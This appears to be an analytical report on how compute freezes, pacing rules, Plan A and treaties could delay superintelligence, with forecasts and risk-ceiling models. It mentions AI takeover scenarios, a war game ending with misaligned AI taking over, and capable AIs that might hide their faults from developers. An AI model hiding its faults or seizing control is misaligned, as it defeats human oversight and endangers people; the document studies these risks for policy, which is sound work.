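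One of the AI Futures Model's developers used an unreleased version to simulate a freeze on compute growth, and shared the results in an informal online exchange. Without the freeze, on one forecaster's settings, the Automated Coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence 1.33 years later. If compute for both training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in 2039 and superintelligence more than five years after that. The freeze therefore delays the Automated Coder by nine years and superintelligence by more than twelve.

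This simulation turns 3 remaining years into 12, compared with 7 under the simple formula. The developer's explanation is that about 70 percent of the growth in research effort comes from compute for experiments, and the rest from people. Without growth in compute, algorithmic progress would gradually fall towards 30 percent of its normal rate, averaging about half the normal rate over the first twelve years. Losing the growth in training compute roughly halves the pace of AI progress, and slower algorithmic progress halves it again.

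In the same model, the delay depends heavily on when the freeze starts. If it starts in 2029 instead of 2027, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, a delay of only about a year, because existing compute keeps producing algorithmic gains for some time and few gains are still needed by 2029. Superintelligence then takes another four years, so the freeze still delays it by nearly four years.

These results come from a quick run on one person's settings. METR has found that changing just the parameter that governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially can move the AI Futures Model's forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The simulated nine-year delay is less than half of that 21-year range.

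### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) focuses on how AI speeds up AI research. Its author, Thomas Kwa, divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people. When AI can do half the tasks, the same staff concentrate on the other half, which doubles the effective amount of labour. When AI can do 99 percent, effective labour rises a hundredfold. Research output rises by less because it also depends on compute.

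With Kwa's settings, which he describes as educated guesses, AI takes over 99 percent of AI research tasks in 2032, and research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. His model has no compute cap, but he expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it.

A freeze causes less delay if AI can find better algorithms without more compute. Suppose AI raises algorithmic progress from threefold to ninefold a year. A threshold that was three years away at the old rates is then 2.1 years away without a freeze and 3.6 years away with one. The freeze therefore causes a delay of about a year and a half, compared with four years at the old rates.

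But a freeze also delays the point at which AI becomes good enough to do the research. An early freeze can postpone the whole acceleration, while a late one comes when the acceleration is already under way. Automated researchers may also run short of compute, which contributes more to research output than labour does in Kwa's settings. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports another possible limit, the difficulty of dividing work among millions of automated researchers and combining the results. On balance, the feedback probably shortens the delay from a late freeze and lengthens the delay from an early one.

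### Growth that slows without any policy

The baseline so far assumes that compute keeps growing at its recent rate, which can't last long. Growth of 4.5-fold a year for 23 years would multiply compute by about a million billion. Anyone who expects transformative AI in 2050 presumably expects compute to grow much more slowly before then.

There are signs of this already. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year, half the rate at which training compute grows. Developers have made up the difference partly by training for longer and using more chips at once. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in a laboratory's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to build it. Laboratories can put off the effect on training for a year or two by giving training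 a larger share of their compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated the effect of such a slowdown by extending OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute grows more slowly from about 2028. In their projection, AI that completes month-long software tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For AI that completes them 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder tasks are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them comes after growth slows. Safety policy causes none of this delay, so a forecaster who attributed it to policy would overstate the policy's effect by several years.

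If normal growth is slower, a one-off cut causes a longer delay because developers take longer to regain what they lost. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improving threefold, removing 99 percent of compute causes a delay of 27 months instead of 21. A freeze, however, causes a shorter delay when normal growth is slower, because it prevents less growth.

Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that its growth then slows steadily, from twofold a year in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. Compute would therefore multiply by about a million between 2027 and 2050. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they would need roughly twelve years to make up for losing all of that growth, so a permanent freeze would delay arrival from 2050 to about 2062, rather than to 2081. If they improved tenfold a year, the delay would be about six years.

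The 2081 date therefore looks too late if algorithms improve without more compute, and may be far too early if they need it. Because both corrections are large, the calculation for a 2050 baseline shows little more than that a permanent freeze might cause a delay of anywhere from several years to many decades. The estimate varies less for a 2030 baseline, where a freeze that starts in 2027 would cause a delay of roughly one to nine years, or longer if progress depends almost entirely on compute.

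### Holdouts and leaks

If one developer stays outside a permanent freeze with a tenth of the leaders' compute, equally good algorithms and normal growth, it reaches the threshold 11 months later than the leaders would have without the freeze. With a hundredth of their compute, it gets there 21 months later. These delays are the same whatever the baseline date, because the freeze now has the same effect as a one-off cut in compute to that developer's level. On the 2050 baseline with the original growth rates, the delay falls from 31 years to less than two.

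A small developer outside the agreement would still have to obtain the chips. If export controls hold its growth to the same level as everyone else's, it matters much less. Worse algorithms would also add to the delay. Whether any outsider can keep growing matters most, and its size when the freeze begins matters less.

A loophole in the rule can also let compute grow. Suppose governments freeze what companies spend on chips instead of how much computing power they use. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. If that continued, compute would grow by about half each year under the freeze, and transformative AI that would have arrived in 2050 would arrive in about 2067 instead of 2081. Smuggled chips would have the same effect if they let compute grow at that rate.

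### What happens when a freeze ends

A temporary freeze raises the problem of compute overhang. Suppose governments freeze compute for ten years from 2027. Algorithms keep improving, so developers lose only the growth in compute. On the 2050 baseline, the delay is 10*c*/(*c* + *a*), or 5.8 years.

This calculation assumes that compute starts growing again from its 2027 level after the freeze. If factories kept making chips during the freeze, and developers could use the whole stockpile the day the freeze ended, compute would jump back to its normal path. On the 2050 baseline, the simple model would then give no delay. On the 2030 baseline, a five-year freeze would cause a delay of two years instead of 2.9, because the capability would arrive as soon as the freeze ended in 2032.

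Neither extreme is likely. Companies that cannot train new models may earn less and buy fewer chips. But most AI chips are used for other work. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. If a freeze covered training but not everyday use, customer demand could keep factories making chips, and much of that capacity could later be used for training. A pause on making chips capable of training would leave a smaller stockpile. And if algorithms need compute for experiments, some delay would remain, because a stockpile would restore the compute at once but not the missed research.

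*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an overhang during the takeoff period, using illustrative inputs. It assumes an 18-month takeoff period and square-root returns to research compute, as in Gan's model of the race between companies. Compute doubles every six months whether or not anyone trains with it. The pause begins at the start of the takeoff period and holds capability fixed until it ends. Development then resumes with all the accumulated compute. The delays below follow from Gan's figures.

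| Length of pause | Takeoff period once development resumes | Delay to the end of the takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 18 months | None |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 36 months | 3.6 months | 21.6 months |

A one-year pause causes a delay of only about five months, because development goes faster afterwards. After a longer pause, this faster development makes up a smaller share of the lost time, but the takeoff is shorter and steeper, which is itself a safety concern. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* notes the AI Futures Project's warning that unused compute could cause a very fast takeoff once an international agreement ended.

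### How long an agreement could hold

Growing compute can also end the pause early. Gan imagines two countries that agree to pause, one of them six months ahead. If the country behind secretly resumes on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. If it waits a year before resuming, it needs only 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, 5.7, because it has more compute by then. The longer the pause lasts, therefore, the less time the leader has to discover a breach and restart its own programme, even though the gap in capability hasn't changed.

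Inspections can deter cheating, but they cost money. In Gan's main example, each country values cooperation at 2.5 units, an open race at 1.0 and a successful secret advance at 3.2. A secret advance that is discovered in time leads to an open race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 percent. Inspectors can achieve that easily when they have a year to find a breach, but they have to work much harder when they have six months. Cooperation is worth 1.5 units more to each country than an open race, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the assumed price, this buys enough monitoring only while the time to respond is at least 6.9 months. The time to respond falls below that at month 18.9 of the pause.

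If the countries then abandoned the agreement and resumed development, the pause would have delayed the end of the takeoff period by only about nine months. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement workable through month 31.8, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. If compute doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A country with as much compute as the leader but six months behind in capability could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement between them would work at the baseline cost of monitoring.

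Month 18.9 is a poor guide to how long a real treaty would last. Gan chose the values that the countries place on each outcome, and says that no evidence guides the underlying values for survival and control. With the much higher catastrophe risks from the takeoff scenario itself, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. It fails before month 6.1 because a country that caught the other cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. In the model, compute also grows at the same rate during a pause, whatever happens to investment. If investment fell, or the agreement limited chip production as well as training, the time to respond would shrink more slowly and the pause could last longer.

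## Policy proposals and the delays they aim for

Most proposals published in 2025 and 2026 would delay superintelligence by between zero and about ten years, though a few have no end date. Nearly all the proposals assume that AI will soon be able to do its own research, so they measure delay from baseline dates around 2030. Some of the figures are forecasts of what a policy would achieve, and others are targets. In several proposals, the delay lasts until developers satisfy a safety condition, and nobody can say in advance how long that would take.

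### Slowing down only past a threshold

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "pace" automated AI development. Pacing means slowing gains in frontier capability so that safety work can keep up. The letter did not specify the size of any slowdown.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has proposed a more specific version. IFP would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to other work, such as spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

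This version has no set length, and the delay is zero if no company ever crosses a threshold. Even after one does, progress could be much faster than today. Suppose automated research would make progress five times as fast as now, and the policy holds it to three times. A capability that is five years away at today's pace would take 20 months instead of 12. The policy would delay it by eight months, but it would still arrive more than three years sooner than at today's pace.

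Nobody knows how close the thresholds are. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarking shows its recent Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. IFP also worries that a government without a prepared policy might react to a crisis with a much cruder one, such as a broad ban on new data centres. If so, preparing a narrow policy now could make a long delay less likely.

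### What one country can do alone

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) proposes four ways for the US government to slow American companies without a treaty.

The simplest proposal is a temporary pause, in which companies would have to use all their compute to serve outside customers, leaving none for training. The AI Futures Project intends this as a stopgap until rules for resuming training are ready. Some progress would continue because staff could still find cheaper ways to run existing models.

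Compute floors would allow a little more research. Companies would have to spend at least 70 percent of their compute on outside customers and at least 25 percent on safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent of compute on them would.

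*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, told a US Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies are estimated to spend about half their compute on AI research. Reducing that share to a tenth would be a fivefold cut, which in Gan's race model would stretch the 18-month takeoff period to about 28 months.

Another option is to let companies use an AI model in their own research only once, say, nine months have passed since it finished training. The more AI speeds up AI research, the more delay this rule would cause. If the speedup is small, the older model is almost as useful as the newest one, and the rule causes little delay. The public would probably get new models before companies could use them for research, so the rule need not delay public access to a model that already exists.

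The last option limits risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require companies to keep that estimate below a threshold such as 1 percent a month. In the AI Futures Project's example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, or about 2.5 percent per company per month with three companies. The project's target is a total risk of 40 percent, which three companies at 1 percent a month each would reach after about 17 months.

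The example therefore allows hardly any delay and relies on companies making each month safer. If they could lower the monthly risk only by going slower, they would have to go about two and a half times slower, stretching the takeoff to nearly four years. The total risk would still be 75 percent, because they would take the same risks over a longer period. A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time to make the next step safer.

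None of these options can last long if China doesn't also slow down. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months. But Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms, so the project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Gan's model gives the same figure for a country that starts six months behind. The project concludes that domestic pacing can gain "at most a year or so", after which the US could speed up again. This forecast depends on a guess about how much of China's progress comes from copying.

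One of the project's own researchers, Eli Lifland, seems to expect even less delay. Hamamoto reports Lifland's estimate that, in an all-out race, it would take about a year to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that could take over the world. Lifland estimates that domestic regulation would add only about six months, and that a US campaign to sabotage Chinese AI would stretch the period to two or three years. Plan A says such a campaign would carry a high risk of war.

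### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12, 2026. The news agency ANI (September 2026) reported that the essay sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI pledged to do the same.

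Evaluators slow development only if someone acts on their findings. Coordination among American companies would slow it too, but would face the same limit as domestic regulation once Chinese companies caught up. Global cooperation could extend the delay. A year or two is therefore a reasonable estimate of the delay the call could achieve without a full treaty, but none of the three steps specifies a length of delay.

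### How Plan A delays superintelligence to 2040

The best-known proposal for a longer delay is Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the US and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* introduced it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Its lead author, Thomas Larsen, told Axios that development should take about a decade.

Hamamoto describes year by year how the delay builds up. In 2029 the US proposes a deal and China accepts. The owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have bought and sold, and each country sends inspectors to the other. All new training runs stop, although companies can keep serving existing models. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent of the compute used for AI.

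By 2030, most other countries have joined and training resumes. From then on, the countries jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability. Companies must publish almost all their research, and regulators steer them towards bigger training runs instead of better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm once others have it. AI reaches the level of top human experts in every field in 2035.

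The countries then pause again, this time for about five years. Very large numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI's goals to match what people intend, while humans and other AIs watch them closely. In 2040 regulators loosen the limits and a careful move towards superintelligence begins.

The length of this delay depends on the capability. In the project's scenario of an all-out race, AI matches top experts in late 2030 and becomes superintelligent in early 2031. Plan A therefore delays expert-level AI by about five years and superintelligence by nine or ten. The project expects expert-level AI to deliver many of the benefits, since it depicts explosive economic growth during the slowdown. If that is right, the delay to the benefits could be much closer to five years than to ten.

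Lifland's estimates also suggest a shorter delay than the scenario does. He expects the period between automated coding and AI that could take over to last about six years under Plan A, compared with one year in a race, which is a delay of five years. This doesn't contradict the scenario, because his figure uses a different endpoint and covers many ways the plan might go. But ten years is a target in a scenario where the US makes good decisions throughout, so a forecast of what a real attempt would achieve should probably be lower.

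### Why the plan aims for about a decade

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo argues for the long pause. He thinks a few months would not be enough to solve alignment, because capable AIs might hide their faults and developers might have to stop and restart several times. Safer methods may also need more compute or time. He doubts that humans working alone could finish the research even in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs thinking a hundred times as fast as people could do so in a few years. The plan therefore requires developers to first build AIs that are good enough to help, and then stop before AIs become too capable to control.

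Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why the plan doesn't go more slowly. He mainly worries that the deal would collapse. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades, but Russia and the US suspended co-operation over Ukraine and the last treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. He also expects chips and algorithms to improve until small groups could train dangerous AI on university equipment, at which point no inspector could find them all. Meanwhile, the world would remain exposed to other dangers that AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

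Secret projects also limit how long a delay can last. Astral Codex Ten assumes that inspectors can locate 98.5 percent of existing chips and that China hides the rest. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the hidden 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The formula for a permanent freeze gives a rough check on this. Suppose one year of normal progress remains, and the secret project has 1.5 percent of the leader's compute and can't get more. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the project would reach the threshold in about six years. At Epoch AI's central estimate of tenfold a year, it would take three and a half years. The wait approaches ten years only if algorithmic progress slows to about twofold a year. The formula leaves out the compute that a secret project needs for its own experiments, which would slow it further. Still,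 the result suggests that Plan A's decade depends on slowing algorithms as well as controlling chips.

The 2040 date is also not firm. 80,000 Hours explains that Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely if researchers haven't solved alignment. In the scenario, trusted AIs take over a few critical functions around 2040, such as preventing nuclear war, which makes waiting much less risky. Alexander thinks that if those AIs then said they needed until 2100 to be sure that superintelligence was safe, people should give them that time. He adds that they would probably have cured ageing by then, in which case the long delay would not deprive people of the benefit that matters most in Bostrom's argument.

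### How likely the authors think Plan A is

80,000 Hours reports that Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Hamamoto reports 3 to 15 percent, the range across five authors in a supplement to the scenario. The ranges may differ partly because the first also covers outcomes similar to Plan A. Kokotajlo has also revised his estimate since publication and discussed his reasons with Lawfare. These estimates are personal judgements, not the output of a model.

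The odds are low mostly for political reasons. Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. American leaders may be quicker to see the danger, but being ahead gives them a reason to keep going. Both governments would have to want a deal at the same time, and early enough for it to work. The authors consider an all-out race the most likely outcome, with individual estimates ranging from 25 to 50 percent.

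They expect political positions to change quickly, which is why they don't give lower odds. Kokotajlo notes that the Trump administration went from opposing nearly all AI regulation to ordering a halt to the deployment of one of Anthropic's models. His team has also run about 100 war games, in which people play governments and companies during a takeoff. In quite a few of them, the US and China agreed to shut down AI development, though usually too late to help. War games are weak evidence about what real leaders would do, particularly when the organisers have spent years arguing that AI is dangerous.

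A 5 to 20 percent chance of a ten-year delay makes the expected delay fairly small, between six months and two years. It does not change the median arrival date.

No government had adopted any of the proposals described here by early October 2026. The White House Accord does not limit the speed of development. The US and China have a bilateral dialogue on AI. IFP would like them to use it to write joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement, which would still be far short of a pause on training.

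### Objections about enforcement and rivals

Some critics think Plan A regulates the wrong thing. It controls large data centres while requiring companies to publish their discoveries, so researchers anywhere might find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. Supporters reply that companies would have less reason to look for such algorithms if they couldn't keep them secret, and that most algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If algorithms can improve without much compute, Plan A, like a compute freeze, would delay superintelligence by less than its supporters expect.

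Regulators would also have to decide which research to allow, and limits on research are much harder to check than limits on chips. A critic imagines an Indian company that publishes a paper on a dataset meant to make its chatbot more pleasant to use. Academics then complain that the model has become subtly more intelligent, although standard tests do not show it. American officials would have to decide whether India had broken the agreement, while also dealing with dozens of unrelated complaints about bias or unfair treatment.

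Kokotajlo worries that smuggling could prevent a deal that both sides want, because the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are and so could not prove that it wasn't hiding any. Alexander says the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. According to the blog Bayesian Investor, AI will probably still be fairly weak at enforcing agreements when Plan A would need it to.

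Plan A would also create a large compute overhang, because it lets countries keep building data centres. Tom Davidson, the researcher behind the earlier takeoff model, has criticised the plan for leaving so much "dry tinder". In response, Plan A proposes that each country make its new data centres easy for the other to destroy. Countries could install remote switches or build in places their rival could easily reach, with China building in Canada and the US in Mongolia. Kokotajlo concedes that governments would argue about who should be able to destroy what, and that this could make the deal fail.

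A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objects that Plan A assumes that by 2028 American politicians will see AI mainly as a race with China, but most of them don't think about it that way. The reader argues that if voters become angry enough about AI, a candidate could promise to take over the companies, which is easier to explain than a treaty with China. The reader also doubts that a government that believed superintelligence was near would leave it in private hands.

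Other critics want the plan to be slower. The blogger thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, agrees that slower would be better if possible, and says the question is what countries can achieve. One of the war games shows how slower but cruder limits could fail. It began with a US–China deal, and governments kept cutting the compute available for AI development without knowing what companies were doing with it. Few people could work with advanced AI, so alignment research made little progress, and several years of delay did not make the technology much safer. A new administration then removed the limits, development raced ahead, and misaligned AI took over.

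### Ending production of training chips

A proposal from October 2026 would stop the manufacture of chips that can train models, for a delay of about ten years or more. It acts earlier in the supply chain than Plan A and avoids most of the compute overhang. As Kokotajlo points out, if a deal that limits new compute collapses, countries have to build the chips before they can use them, which takes time.

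Whether the stop would cause a ten-year delay depends on the baseline arrival date and on what happens to existing chips. If developers kept the chips they had, the policy would resemble a freeze on compute, which would probably delay a 2030 arrival by less than ten years. For a longer delay, governments would probably have to restrict existing chips too, or algorithmic progress would have to nearly halt. If transformative AI would otherwise arrive in 2050, the stop would have to last about 17 years to cause a ten-year delay, assuming algorithms kept improving at their usual rate.

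Some people who prefer to limit the supply of chips are more optimistic. One participant in an online discussion of Plan A thought that heavy restrictions on compute might provide 15 to 30 extra years on their own. However, a secret project with a modest number of chips would be a bigger threat if nobody else could advance. Kokotajlo prefers Plan A partly for this reason, since it would let governments allow open projects to move just fast enough to stay ahead of any hidden one.

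The effect on benefits would depend on how the rule defined a training chip. If factories could still make chips that only run models, use of existing models could keep growing during the stop. But many chips that run models can also train them, so a strict rule would probably restrict both uses.

### A treaty with no end date

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban that lasts until people know how to build superintelligence safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which they did not write, contains the full text of an example treaty with a similar aim. It acknowledges that the US would give up its technological lead, that inspections might leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. People would also go without some beneficial AI. It argues that these drawbacks are worth accepting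 because a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

The treaty could end only once researchers solved the safety problem. That might take five years or never happen, so the treaty is the only proposal here whose stated terms could easily delay superintelligence past 2100 from any baseline.

The AI Futures Project wrote its own plan for a global shutdown, called Plan S. In Hamamoto's account, governments track most AI chips, verify that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models stay in use, and people get about twice as much access to them because compute moves from training to serving customers. AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning, and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

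If two years of full-speed progress remained at the start of 2029, slowing progress tenfold would postpone superintelligence to 2049. The wait would actually be longer, because much of the progress in those two years would have come from AI speeding up its own research, which the ban would prevent. The delay therefore depends more on how long the shutdown lasts than on how fast research continues despite it. Plan A predicts that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". On that forecast, a treaty with no end date would cause about as long a delay as Plan A would.

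They say that Plan S might be better than their own proposal because it is simpler, which gives regulators fewer ways to get it wrong. But they object that alignment researchers would learn less while AI capabilities stood still, so the world would be less prepared if the treaty collapsed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to advocating a shutdown if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable. The disagreement is therefore largely about how long a treaty would last.

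### Which proposals could reach 2100

The table lists the proposals from shortest to longest delay. The last column shows how late the baseline would have to be for the stated delay to push superintelligence to 2100.

| Proposal | Instrument | Delay | What ends it | Kind of figure | Baseline needed to reach 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP's if-then pacing | Moving resources away from research that crosses a risk threshold | None stated, possibly zero | Safer methods or better defences | Condition | Cannot be calculated |
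| Four domestic options | A pause, compute floors, a lag on research models, or a risk limit | At most a year or so | A rival catches up | Forecast | About 2099 |
| Amodei's call | Outside evaluators, then coordination on pace | A year or two | Rivals catch up, unless they join | Inference from its steps | About 2098 |
| Plan A | US–China deal with a ceiling on capability | About ten years | Confidence in alignment, or collapse of the deal | Target, with a condition | 2090 |
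| End to training chips | Ban on manufacture | About ten years or more | Governments allow production again | Target | 2090 or somewhat earlier |
| Open-ended treaty | Ban on developing superintelligence | No limit | Proof of safety, or collapse of the treaty | Condition | Any, if the treaty lasts |

None of the proposals with a stated length would delay superintelligence from 2050 to anywhere near 2100. Plan A would delay it to about 2060 if countries began the plan shortly before AI could automate its own research. If they began in 2029 and AI was still decades from that point, the plan's ceiling on capability would restrict little for a long time. Alexander accepts that his argument depends on the early baseline. He writes that if AI is on course only for some useful inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of the plan really matters.

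To delay superintelligence to the end of the century, governments would therefore have to keep an open-ended treaty in force, or keep extending a Plan A pause, for 50 to 70 years, depending on the baseline. Agreements can last that long, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. But that treaty let the leading powers keep their weapons, while an AI treaty would require them to give up the technology they most want. If an AI treaty lasted about 30 years, like the START agreements, it would move superintelligence from 2030 to around 2060, or from 2050 to around 2080.

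## Theoretical models of how long to wait

Supporters of Plan A and similar proposals choose the length of a delay largely by judgement. Two papers from 2026 instead calculate it from stated assumptions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, calculates how much delay a government causes by limiting the monthly risk of catastrophe. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* looks for the delay that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy. In their central cases, the delays range from several months to about ten years. Both results depend mainly on how quickly safety research lowers the risk, which nobody has measured.

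### Hazard and safety knowledge

The catastrophe in Gan's model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The hazard at any time is the chance per month that this happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of *H* gives a probability of 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which gives an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. A 75 percent chance requires a total hazard of about 1.39.

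Part of the danger, the "state hazard," comes from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up every month. The rest, the "step hazard," comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Slowing development therefore adds months of state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, so on its own it makes a catastrophe more likely.

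What researchers learn in the extra time lowers both kinds of hazard in the same proportion. If *h* is the state hazard, *k* the step hazard per unit of capability, *v* the speed at which capability rises and *S* the stock of safety knowledge, the monthly hazard is:

(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to *S* halves the hazard. Knowledge carries over in the main version of the model, so a month of research today also makes every later, stronger system safer.

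In the paper's worked scenario, a lab normally gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. With that 5 percent, a month of safety research cuts all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Moving every chip to safety research multiplies its compute by 20 but makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because Gan assumes that returns diminish and that some learning needs no dedicated compute. At that rate, the lab would halve the hazard about every 2.9 months.

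### How much delay a risk ceiling requires

A government in this model commits to keeping the hazard below a ceiling and to delaying no capability milestone by more than 12 months, since a rival could otherwise catch up. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month in total, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. At full speed, takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, as in the AI Futures Project's example.

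Without any safety knowledge, the last model of the takeoff period would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, and the catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. Cutting the hazard to the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings, which would take at least 17.2 months even if a lab did nothing else.

The 17.2 months is the shortest possible length for the whole takeoff period. The period lasts 18 months anyway, so this minimum does not by itself force any delay. It is also too optimistic, because a lab that used all its compute for safety would never build the last model. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, the minimum exceeds the 30 months that the period can last at most (18 plus the 12 allowed), and no rule can keep both promises.

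Gan also simulates a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling and shifts the freed compute to safety research. The table gives the lab's delay at three levels of productivity. The shortest possible delays follow from the 17.2-month minimum.

| Productivity of safety research, relative to the scenario | Shortest possible delay | Simulated delay | Catastrophe risk at full speed | Catastrophe risk under the ceiling |
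|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | 12 months | 75.0% | 64.5% |
| 50% | 16 months | 33 months | 93.5% | 88.1% |
| 25% | 51 months | 76 months | 97.9% | 98.6% |

Gan set the ceiling at the level that produces the 12-month delay in the top row, so that delay is not a finding. When safety research is half as productive, the same ceiling causes almost three times as much delay. When it is a quarter as productive, the lab waits more than six years and ends up slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe than if it had not slowed at all. This can happen because the ceiling limits only the risk in each month, and a lab can spend many months just below it. Thirty months at the ceiling would add up to a 77 percent risk.

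By the same arithmetic, a ceiling would force a delay of at least ten years if safety research were an eighth as productive as the scenario assumes, and at least fifty years if it were about one thirty-sixth as productive. These delays are measured from when AI automates coding, so they are the same whether that happens in 2029 or 2049.

Pauses of a set length and fixed limits on research compute settle the dates in advance, so uncertainty about safety research makes the level of risk uncertain rather than the length of the delay. A government's choice between these rules and a ceiling on monthly risk would depend on whether it cares more about a predictable delay or about limiting that risk.

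### Learning first, and what customers lose

Gan finds a better way for the simulated lab above to keep its promises. The lab stops capability work at the start, puts all its compute into safety research for some months, and then follows its original development path. Because compute doubles every six months, capability research that would have taken half of the lab's compute takes only an eighth after a year's wait, and most of the rest can go to safety. Every milestone is delayed by exactly the length of the wait.

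Customers are worse off as a result, and they get no service while the lab does only safety research. The paper combines the losses from reduced service and later improvements into a single measure of the value of services, which has diminishing returns to both quantity and quality.

| Policy | Delay | Lowest productivity at which it keeps both promises | Loss of services over five years | Loss over two years | Catastrophe risk at the scenario's productivity |
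|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year of safety research, then all spare compute for safety | 12 months | 69% | 13% | 100% | 2% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% share | 12 months | 108% | 4.7% | 51% | 9% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then a 40% share | 7.5 months | 100% | 4.1% | 52% | 8% |

The first policy, the most cautious, works even if safety research is 31 percent less productive than the scenario assumes, but customers get nothing until month 30. The 7.5-month policy is the cheapest that keeps both promises if research is as productive as the scenario assumes, but it leaves no margin for error. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce both the delay and the cost, because a government could choose the 7.5-month policy with confidence.

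The five-year losses look small partly because full service resumes once the takeoff ends, when AI is far better and compute far more plentiful. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the cautious policy loses 43 percent of five-year services, because customers wait until month 48 of 60. The policy with the smallest loss gives up 6.1 percent and includes only 4.7 months of safety research at the start.

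### Where the numbers come from

Gan acknowledges that almost every input is somebody's judgement. The 18 months, the 75 percent risk and the year's lead come from the AI Futures Project, and the productivity of safety research comes from it indirectly. The project guesses that outside risk assessments could lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treats this as the effect of a 12-month pause and solves for the productivity that would produce it. If that guess is wrong, the 17.2-month and 7.5-month figures are wrong too.

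Many people think the risk is much lower than 75 percent. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and surveys in which AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent. Rerunning the scenario with lower risks leaves the productivity thresholds unchanged, but only because the ceiling on risk is lowered in the same proportion. If the risk at full speed were 25 percent and the ceiling stayed the same, the minimum delay would fall from 17.2 months to about 10.5. A government that set the ceiling first would therefore cause less delay if AI turned out to be safer.

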